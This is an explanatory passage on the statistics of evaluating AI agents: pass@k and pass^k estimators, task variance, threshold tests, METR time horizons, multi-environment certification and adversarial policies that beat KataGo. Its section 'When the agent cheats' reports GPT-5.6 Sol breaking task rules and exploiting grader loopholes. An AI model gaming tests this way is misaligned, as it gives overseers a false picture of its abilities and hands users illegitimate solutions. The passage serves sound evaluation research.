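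A relative threshold avoids this difficulty. In its worst environment, A obtains one-third of the best success probability available from either action, and B obtains one-half, so B is the better choice. An agent that picks A with probability three-sevenths and B otherwise does better than either. It obtains at least five-sevenths of the best available probability in every environment, as long as the environment is fixed before the agent makes its random choice.

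## Repeated runs of language-model agents on benchmarks

People who test language-model agents usually estimate ρ(x) from repeated runs on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule. Besides the mean pass rate, which is the average success of a single run, they commonly report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed:

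pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ(x))ᵏ and pass^k = ρ(x)ᵏ.

Testers average these values over all the tasks in a benchmark. The opening section compared agent A, which always solves two of four problems and never solves the other two, with agent B, which solves each of the four half the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@8 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| pass^8 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

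pass@8 matters most to a user who can check answers and try again, and pass^8 to a company that wants its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a tester runs an agent N times on a task and c of the runs succeed. The obvious estimate of pass^k, (c/N)ᵏ, is too high on average. For example, if ρ(x) = 1/2, the true value of pass^2 is 1/4. Two runs give zero, one or two successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the corresponding estimates are 0, 1/4 and 1, so the expected value of the estimate is 3/8. The obvious estimate of pass@k is too low on average for the same reason.

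Milletarì and Kundu recommend two estimators that are right on average:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. The first formula gives the share of these groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every run succeeded. Each group is a set of k independent runs, so both estimates are unbiased. With ten successes in 20 runs, the second formula gives a pass^5 of 0.016, about half the 0.031 obtained by raising the observed success rate to the fifth power.

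A single estimate can still be far off. After three successes in ten runs, the formula for pass@8 gives exactly 1, because any eight of the ten runs include a success. If ρ(x) is really 0.3, the true value is 0.94.

Testers must apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results. Agent A's mean pass rate is 0.5, and a tester who put that mean into the pass@8 formula would get 0.996 instead of the correct value, 0.5.

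Milletarì and Kundu used these measures to compare a language model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks, such as handling bookings and bank customers' requests. The mean pass rate rose in all five areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking. But the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20. The improvement in pass^k was more noticeable. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Even in banking, where the gain was largest, the observed pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

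### Variation between tasks and within a task

A mean pass rate can differ from its true value for two reasons. The agent may have been lucky or unlucky in its runs, and the benchmark may contain unusually easy or hard tasks. If a tester draws M tasks independently from a larger population and runs the agent N times on each, the variance of the mean pass rate is

τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(NM).

The first term comes from differences between tasks, and τ² is the variance of ρ(x) across the task population. The second comes from randomness within each task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, because a hundred runs on one task give no information about the tasks the tester did not draw.

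Agents A and B are the two extremes. If each agent runs once on each of 100 tasks drawn from a large population like the four problems above, its mean pass rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 25 runs per task, B's standard error falls to 1 point, but A's stays at 5 because A gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent attempted each of 20 tasks 20 times, with each task's success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its mean pass rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, about three times too small.

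The larger figure applies to claims about the population of tasks. If the claim concerns only those 20 tasks, differences between tasks don't add to the standard error, which is 2.0 points. More runs can make this error as small as the tester likes. Neither figure accounts for differences between the benchmark's tasks and those the agent will meet in use.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, measured both kinds of variation in a coding agent built on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. Each task was to fix a reported fault in a public Python project, and a run succeeded if its changes passed a set of tests. The agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions, and succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. AI agents carried out the experiments and wrote the text, but the result of every run is public.

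Randomness within tasks accounted for only about a third of the variance in a single run's outcome. If the tasks were independent draws from a wider population, these figures imply the following standard errors for a claim about that population.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 128 | 4 | 3.0 points |
| 128 | unlimited | 2.8 points |
| 512 | 1 | 1.8 points |

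Spreading the same 512 runs over 512 tasks would therefore help far more than any number of further runs on the original 128 tasks.

The tasks were not fully independent, however, because results on tasks from the same project tend to be correlated. Nguyen tested a modified agent, which succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, while the original succeeded in 97. The gap was 2.9 times the standard deviation that randomness within tasks would produce, so the modified agent was very probably better on those 128 tasks. But a test that accounted for the correlation by treating the 19 projects as the units gave a p-value of 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance. The evidence that the improvement would extend to other projects was therefore too weak to meet that limit.

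Nguyen had also chosen this agent because it did best in an earlier comparison, which creates a further bias. Three modified agents had led the original by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points on a separate set of 48 tasks. On new tasks, the first two did slightly worse than the original and the third did 4.1 points better. Nguyen estimates that if five variants were all exactly as good as the original, the best of them would lead it by 2.4 points on average in a comparison of that size.

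### How many runs support a threshold claim

Eight successes in eight runs support, at the 95% confidence level, the claim that an agent solves a particular task with probability at least two-thirds. If the success probability ρ(x) were below two-thirds, all eight runs would succeed with probability less than (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%. Seven successes in seven runs are not enough, because (2/3)⁷ is 5.9%.

The table gives the number of runs needed for other thresholds, and for plans that allow some failures.

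| Threshold for ρ(x) | No failures | At most one failure | At most two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The shortest plan, which requires eight successes in eight runs, often rejects good agents. An agent with ρ(x) = 0.9 passes it only 43% of the time, but passes the 17-run test, which allows up to two failures, 76% of the time.

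The tester must choose the number of runs beforehand. An agent that succeeds half the time will eventually produce eight successes in a row, after 510 runs on average, so a tester who waits for such a streak has shown nothing. Testing many tasks also produces passes by chance. If ρ(x) were just under two-thirds on each of a thousand tasks, the agent would pass the eight-run test on about 39 of them.

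Repeated failure is just as easy to over-interpret. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. After eight failures, the 95% upper limit on ρ(x) is 31%. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N) with p as the observed pass rate, gives zero after eight failures or eight successes. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a standard error of zero does not mean ρ(x) is known to be 0 or 1.

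In Nguyen's study, the original coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It solved 10 tasks every time and 35 some of the time, and never solved the other 83. Two modified agents then made 664 runs on those 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once, with ten successes in total. Nguyen did not count these seven as new abilities, because the original agent might also have solved them with a few more runs.

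The ten successes suggest that the modified agents' success rate on most of the 83 tasks was well below 10%. If the agents had solved each task 10% of the time, they would have succeeded about 66 times.

### Estimating rare successes

The estimator of pass@k needs at least k runs on each task, which takes a lot of computation when k is large. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) predict pass@k for up to 10,000 attempts from far fewer runs. They assume that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the observed successes and failures. On mathematics problems, programming contests and attempts to obtain harmful answers, their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 actual runs per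 problem.

They also give more runs to the hardest tasks. If the tester knew every ρ(x), the best number of runs for each task would be proportional to

√( ρ(x)(1 − ρ(x))²ᵏ⁻¹ ).

This is largest at ρ(x) = 1/(2k), so for k = 100, runs are most useful on tasks the agent solves about once in 200 attempts. A task it solves half the time needs almost no runs, because 100 attempts are practically certain to include a success.

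Any such prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve near zero. An agent will almost certainly fail ten times in a row whether ρ(x) is 0 or 0.001, but over 10,000 attempts it will almost certainly succeed at least once if ρ(x) is 0.001.

Another approach is to break a task into steps, because success on individual steps may be much easier to observe than success on the whole task, which takes 1/p runs on average to see once if the agent succeeds with probability p. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested a method that estimates the success rate of each step, given that the previous ones are complete, and multiplies the rates together. When they graded only the final answer, the true success rate lay outside the method's confidence interval on seven of ten tasks. The method underestimated the success rate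 because it counted only one route to the answer, and the agents sometimes found others.

A second method did even worse. At each step, a human expert picks the most promising of several continuations, and the method multiplies its estimate by at most one-half, even if nearly all the continuations would work. A task with ten trivial steps would therefore get an estimate below one in a thousand. Both errors are dangerous in safety testing, where a tester may need to know whether an agent could occasionally do something harmful.

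### What published results mean by "solved"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a model made by Anthropic. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to the extract in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI called Mythos Preview the first model to solve this test from start to finish, "in 3 out of its 10 attempts".

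This result would not meet a two-thirds threshold. If ρ(x) were two-thirds, an agent would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts only 2% of the time. But the lower standard makes sense for a dangerous ability, because an attacker may be able to try again. With ρ(x) = 0.3, four independent attempts include at least one success 76% of the time. Real attempts may not be independent, since a failed attack can alert the defenders. AISI also notes that its simulated networks are small and undefended.

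In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. This could be a real improvement, but the samples are too small to be sure. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The newer version also solved a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that network before.

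One success is enough when the aim is to answer an open question. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The official evaluation gives each model one attempt per problem, but Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, also lists solutions from elsewhere. By about the end of October 2026, it counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI.

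The score of two measures a model's performance with a fixed budget, unlike the count of 17, which reflects the state of mathematics. With one attempt per problem, the score gives little information about ρ(x) for any single problem. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would also score two on average, but with 100 attempts per problem it would solve about 65 of the 68.

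Counting a task as solved if any of several agents solves it has a similar effect. Nguyen ran six versions of an agent that used a larger model once each on 70 tasks. The best version solved 44 tasks, and the six together solved 50. Some of the extra six may be due to the additional attempts, because if every version solves a task half the time, at least one of them will almost certainly solve it.

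In research on training, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* calls a model "δ-capable" of a task if its success probability ρ(x) is at least δ. It sets δ at 1/8, so the expected number of successes in eight attempts is at least one. At exactly 1/8, the probability of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 66%. The definition is therefore almost the same as a two-thirds threshold for a user who has a perfect checker and can make eight attempts.

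The researchers use this threshold to argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Suppose a task has five independent steps and a model completes each with probability 0.3. It completes the whole task with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, far below their limit for inability of about 2.3%. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model completes the whole task 17% of the time and becomes δ-capable. Whether this improvement counts as a new ability depends on the threshold. By the two-thirds standard, the model still can't do the task, because it would have to complete each step 92% of the time.

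The next table gives the probability that a task would count as solved under four rules.

| Rule | ρ(x) = 0.1 | ρ(x) = 0.3 | ρ(x) = 2/3 | ρ(x) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 10% | 30% | 67% | 90% |
| At least one success in ten runs | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Eight successes in eight runs | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% | 43% |
| At least 15 successes in 17 runs | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% | 76% |

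A task that the agent solves three times in ten nearly always counts as solved under the second rule and almost never under the last two.

### Certifying a model in many environments

Users often want to know that a model works in each of several environments, such as different languages or industries. Each environment is a separate task distribution, and a good average over all of them can hide a poor result in one. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask how many runs a tester needs to estimate a randomised model's failure rate in each of m environments to within ε.

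Without further assumptions, the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to m/ε². In the proof, each environment contains a single question, which the model gets wrong with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε, chosen by an independent coin toss for each environment. An estimate within ε would reveal the result of the toss, and this takes on the order of 1/ε² runs. Runs in one environment provide no information about the others, so the tester needs that many runs in each of the m environments. The bound still holds if the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers, or only wants to know the failure rate in the worst environment.

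Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,659 runs in each of 100 environments, or 165,900 runs in total, are enough to estimate all 100 failure rates to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

Fewer runs are needed if the environments overlap, because one run can then count towards several estimates. Suppose each environment draws uniformly from a different half of a common pool of questions. The tester can draw questions from the whole pool and, for each environment, give double weight to results on its own questions and zero weight to the rest, then average over all the runs. By the same inequality, 6,636 runs are now enough for all 100 environments, which is 25 times fewer than before.

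Wu and colleagues measure overlap with a quantity called the χ²-radius. Let pᵢ be the distribution of questions in environment i and q the distribution from which the tester draws. Then

V = min over q, max over i, of E[(pᵢ/q − 1)²], with questions drawn from q.

In the example, pᵢ/q is always 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. If m environments have no questions in common, V is m − 1. The number of runs needed is at most of the order of

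(1 + V) × log(m/α) / ε²,

where α is the allowed probability that any estimate is off by more than ε. When V is small, doubling the number of environments therefore adds only a little to the cost. The logarithm is unavoidable, since some families of environments with V no greater than 1 require at least on the order of log(m)/ε² runs.

To calculate the weights for this method, the tester needs to know how likely each question is in every environment. That is realistic for a benchmark built from labelled categories, but much less so for the requests that users in different countries will send to a model, of which the tester may have only a sample.

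Overlap also doesn't help guarantee success on every input. Wu and colleagues consider programs that receive n bits and fail on some unknown set of inputs. A very small program can fail only on one block of consecutive inputs, because it only has to compare its input with the two ends of the block. Suppose the inputs have 50 bits and a randomly placed block contains 1,001 of them. A tester who makes 280 billion queries will miss the whole block at least three-quarters of the time, and will then see the same results as for a program that never fails.

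Knowing more about the program can make testing much easier. For example, suppose a tester knows that a program computes some parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in some chosen set are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random inputs will expose a wrong one more than 99.9% of the time.

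## Task length at 50% and at 80% success

A benchmark score depends on how hard the benchmark's tasks are, so scores from different benchmarks are difficult to compare. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead reports a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with 50% probability, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

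### From timed tasks to a horizon

The method has four steps:

1. Time people on each task. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which took people between a second and 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.
2. Run the agent about eight times on each task and grade every run as a success or a failure.
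3. Fit a curve that gives the agent's success probability on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The fit chooses h and β separately for each agent.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen threshold.

At t = h the curve gives one-half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In an analysis of March 2026, METR gives the horizon for any threshold p as

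h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its slope was therefore about 1, and the curve gives it a success probability of 33% on two-hour tasks and 90% on tasks of six or seven minutes.

A time horizon depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to fix some faults in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The kind of task affects the horizon even more. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

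### Why the headline figure uses 50%

Ord (2025) writes in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. A very high threshold needs a large set of tasks with almost no grading errors. If the grading program wrongly rejects every answer on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent cannot reach 99%, whereas the same fault would only lower a score of 50% to 49%. Kwa and colleagues also say they can't rule out that an agent able to do month-long tasks half the time would transform society.

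Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. He notes that there are no figures for 95% or 99%, and that a task suite that looks nearly saturated at 50% success still has plenty of room to measure progress at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, wants horizons measured at 80% success on real work. He says these horizons are much shorter and are growing more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

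OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support to Naam. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. METR had credited Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The two results come from different models, and OpenAI estimated its task lengths and success rates itself, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Lower success on real work is to be expected, however, because Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources or a changing environment, and found that success rates were about eight percentage points lower for each additional feature.

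### Half the tasks, or half the time

A 50% horizon of one hour could mean that the agent always solves half of the one-hour tasks, like agent A in the opening section, or that it solves each of them half the time, like agent B. METR's fitting procedure gives both agents exactly the same curve. It chooses the curve that makes the results most likely, and a task with observed success rate S and predicted probability p contributes

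S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)

to the quantity it maximises. Two equally weighted tasks of the same length have the same p. If their success rates are 1 and 0, they contribute ln p + ln(1 − p) in total. If both rates are one-half, the total is the same. Only the confidence interval would differ. METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs, and A's results change more than B's when the tasks do.

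Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's suite includes five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, all rated at eight hours. In the March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25%, 50% and 100% on them. The average of 40% is a poor estimate of the success rate on any one of the five. A two-level guarantee would need the rate on each task, which the curve doesn't preserve.

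### Typical and marginal success

Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls these the "typical" and "marginal" horizons. The typical horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task picked at random from those of that length.

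Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 on tasks of typical difficulty. Suppose also that, at every length, one-third of tasks are typical, one-third are as easy for the agent as typical tasks a tenth as long, and one-third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long.

| Task length | Easy task | Typical task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
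| 15 minutes | 98% | 80% | 29% | 69% |
| 6 minutes | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |

At 60 minutes, the easy tasks raise the average as much as the hard ones lower it, so the two definitions agree. At 15 minutes, the agent succeeds on 80% of its runs on typical tasks, so the typical 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Its success rate can be at most 20 points higher on easy tasks but much lower on hard ones, so the marginal 80% horizon is only 6 minutes. If the easy and hard tasks differ from typical ones by a factor of 50 instead of ten, the marginal horizon is 1.6 minutes.

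The critic fitted a model with a separate difficulty for each task and concluded that the typical and marginal horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten at 80% success. He argued that METR overstates what agents can do because it reports something close to the typical horizon. But METR's curve follows the average success of all tasks at each length, so it gives roughly the marginal horizon, which is the right one for a user who knows only how long a task would take a person. In the example, average success is 50% at 60 minutes, 69% at 15 and 80% at 6. A curve with a slope of 0.6 passes within about one percentage point of all three, so METR would report an 80% horizon of about 6 minutes.

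Kwa made this objection in a reply to the post. He added that METR could not have computed the typical figure, because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The critic conceded that he was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that the figure clearly fits either definition.

The estimates still differ widely. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the critic's model gives a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. For a more recent model, Kwa compared the critic's figures of about 110 and 5 minutes with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR also calculated marginal 80% horizons and got about twice METR's figures for recent models. He suspected that the critic's estimates were too low because they included tasks whose lengths researchers had only guessed. An error in a guessed length looks like a difference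 in difficulty, so the model overestimates how much difficulty varies. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human completion times.

METR's March 2026 analysis includes an estimate of success at each task length that draws on tasks of similar length and doesn't assume a particular curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from the standard curve. If METR's figure were ten times too high for a random task, estimated success should have dropped to 80% at around seven minutes. The estimate is coarse because every point uses half of all the tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with a tenfold overstatement.

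### How modelling choices affect each threshold

METR wrote the March analysis after correcting a software mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices in the analysis, and many of them moved the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions.

Failures on very easy tasks are one reason. A failure where the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success adds three times as large a penalty to the fit as one where it predicted 90%. Fitting the curve to reduce this penalty makes it shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When the analyst replaced every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, its headline score, the 50% horizon, fell from 12 hours to 9.

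Errors in task lengths have a similar effect. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the estimated true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are especially likely to be too long. The analyst estimated the effect by adding more noise to the lengths and projecting the trend back to zero noise. The analyst warned that the result is very uncertain.

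| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Most of these choices matter less than the selection of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The suite had about 230 tasks by then, none longer than 30 hours. METR warns on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The shortage of long tasks weakens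 the original case for 50%, because a strong agent's curve now crosses 50% near the length of the suite's longest tasks, but crosses 80% at an hour or two, where the suite has both shorter and longer tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If an agent's success rate is close to 80% throughout the 2-to-30-minute range, a change of a few percentage points could move its 80% horizon from one end to the other.

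### A constant rate of failure

Ord suggests a simpler curve, with no slope to estimate. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has got. Its success probability then falls by half with every additional stretch of length h:

success probability = 2^(−t/h).

This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps and the agent had to get all of them right. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success probability. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

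Ord's curve fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 0.8³ chance, or about one-half, of completing three in a row. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord considers the difference within the margin of error. He judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve did, and he preferred his because it has one adjustable number instead of two.

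| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR's curve | Constant rate of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 11% | 0.4% |

The curves differ most on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues recorded a 4% success rate for this model on the seven eight-hour tasks in their suite. That rate is between the two curves' predictions, but it reflects only about two successes in about 56 runs.

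Later models fit Ord's ratio much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's figures for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 0.10, or 0.17 after the adjustment for errors in task lengths. Under the half-life model, an agent with a half-life of 12 hours should fail a one-minute task only about once in a thousand runs, so a few failures on easy tasks are enough to contradict it. Without the failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the ratio for Opus 4.6 would be above 0.22.

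Differences in difficulty also lower the ratio, even if the agent fails at a constant rate on each task. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length have ten times the failure rate of the other half. The hard tasks then cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the average success rate up at long lengths. The ratio falls to about 0.24, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or to 0.15 if the difference is a hundredfold. Ord uses the same reasoning to explain the results of METR's human testers. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would predict 6%. The testers may have differed in skill, or people may be better at recovering from mistakes.

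A ratio below 0.322 is therefore not evidence against a constant rate of failure on individual tasks. It does mean the half-life formula is unreliable for converting a published 50% horizon into an 80% or 99% one. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times METR's figure.

### When the agent cheats

All these calculations assume that testers know which runs succeeded. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking a task's rules or exploiting loopholes. METR normally counts such a run as a failure. R&D World gives the results under three rules for scoring these runs.

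| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Suppose ten runs on one task include three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts to cheat that the grading program accepts. The success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The task's length could therefore be above, at or below the agent's 50% horizon, depending on which rule is used.

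Counting cheating as failure gives the probability that a user receives a legitimate solution, which is what a user needs to know, but it may understate ability, because the agent might have solved the task if it had tried to do so honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the grading program. Discarding runs with cheating changes the task distribution. If an agent cheats every time on the tasks it finds hardest, those tasks disappear from the data and its horizon rises. In Sol's case, discarding these runs removed the results for several of the longest tasks, which are also among the most informative.

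A shallow curve magnifies these differences. With a slope of 0.6, about that of Opus 4.6, raising the success rate on 11.3-hour tasks from 50% to 70% would move the 50% horizon to 46 hours, well beyond the longest task in the suite.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. One task was to design a new test for AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also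 becoming harder to measure.

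## Go programs against opponents trained to beat them

In a board game, each opponent can count as an instance x, and ρ(x) is then the program's probability of beating that opponent. A program's rating summarises its results against the opponents it usually meets, so it describes performance under a distribution of opponents. The rating can be a poor guide to performance in the worst case, as it is for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

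In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to explore possible continuations. Users set the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

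Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo plays better than any human once it has more than 128 visits. They estimated that with 512 visits it is over 600 rating points above the world's top player, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two games out of three against KataGo with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match he had called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

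### Training an opponent against one program

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights directly. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves:

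1. It started with random weights and played against an early, weak version of KataGo. To choose a move, it searched ahead and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.
2. Whenever it won more than half of its games, the researchers switched to a later version of KataGo.
3. Once it could beat the latest version without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, a few stray enemy stones can cost a player a large territory unless she captures them first. KataGo passed before capturing such stones, and the adversary then passed to end the game. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games.

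Repeating the training against this modified KataGo produced a second adversary, which uses a different method called the cyclic attack. This adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such networks misjudge groups that loop round and connect to themselves. These groups are very rare in normal games.

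The table shows how the original KataGo, without the passing rule, did against the second adversary. The last column is a one-sided 95% limit calculated from the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | KataGo's win rate | Upper limit on ρ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 18% | 29% |
| 10 million | 50 | 28% | 40% |

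More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

Training the second adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. A version trained with about half that amount already won 94% of its games when KataGo used the passing rule and 4,096 visits.

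### Why the adversary loses to beginners

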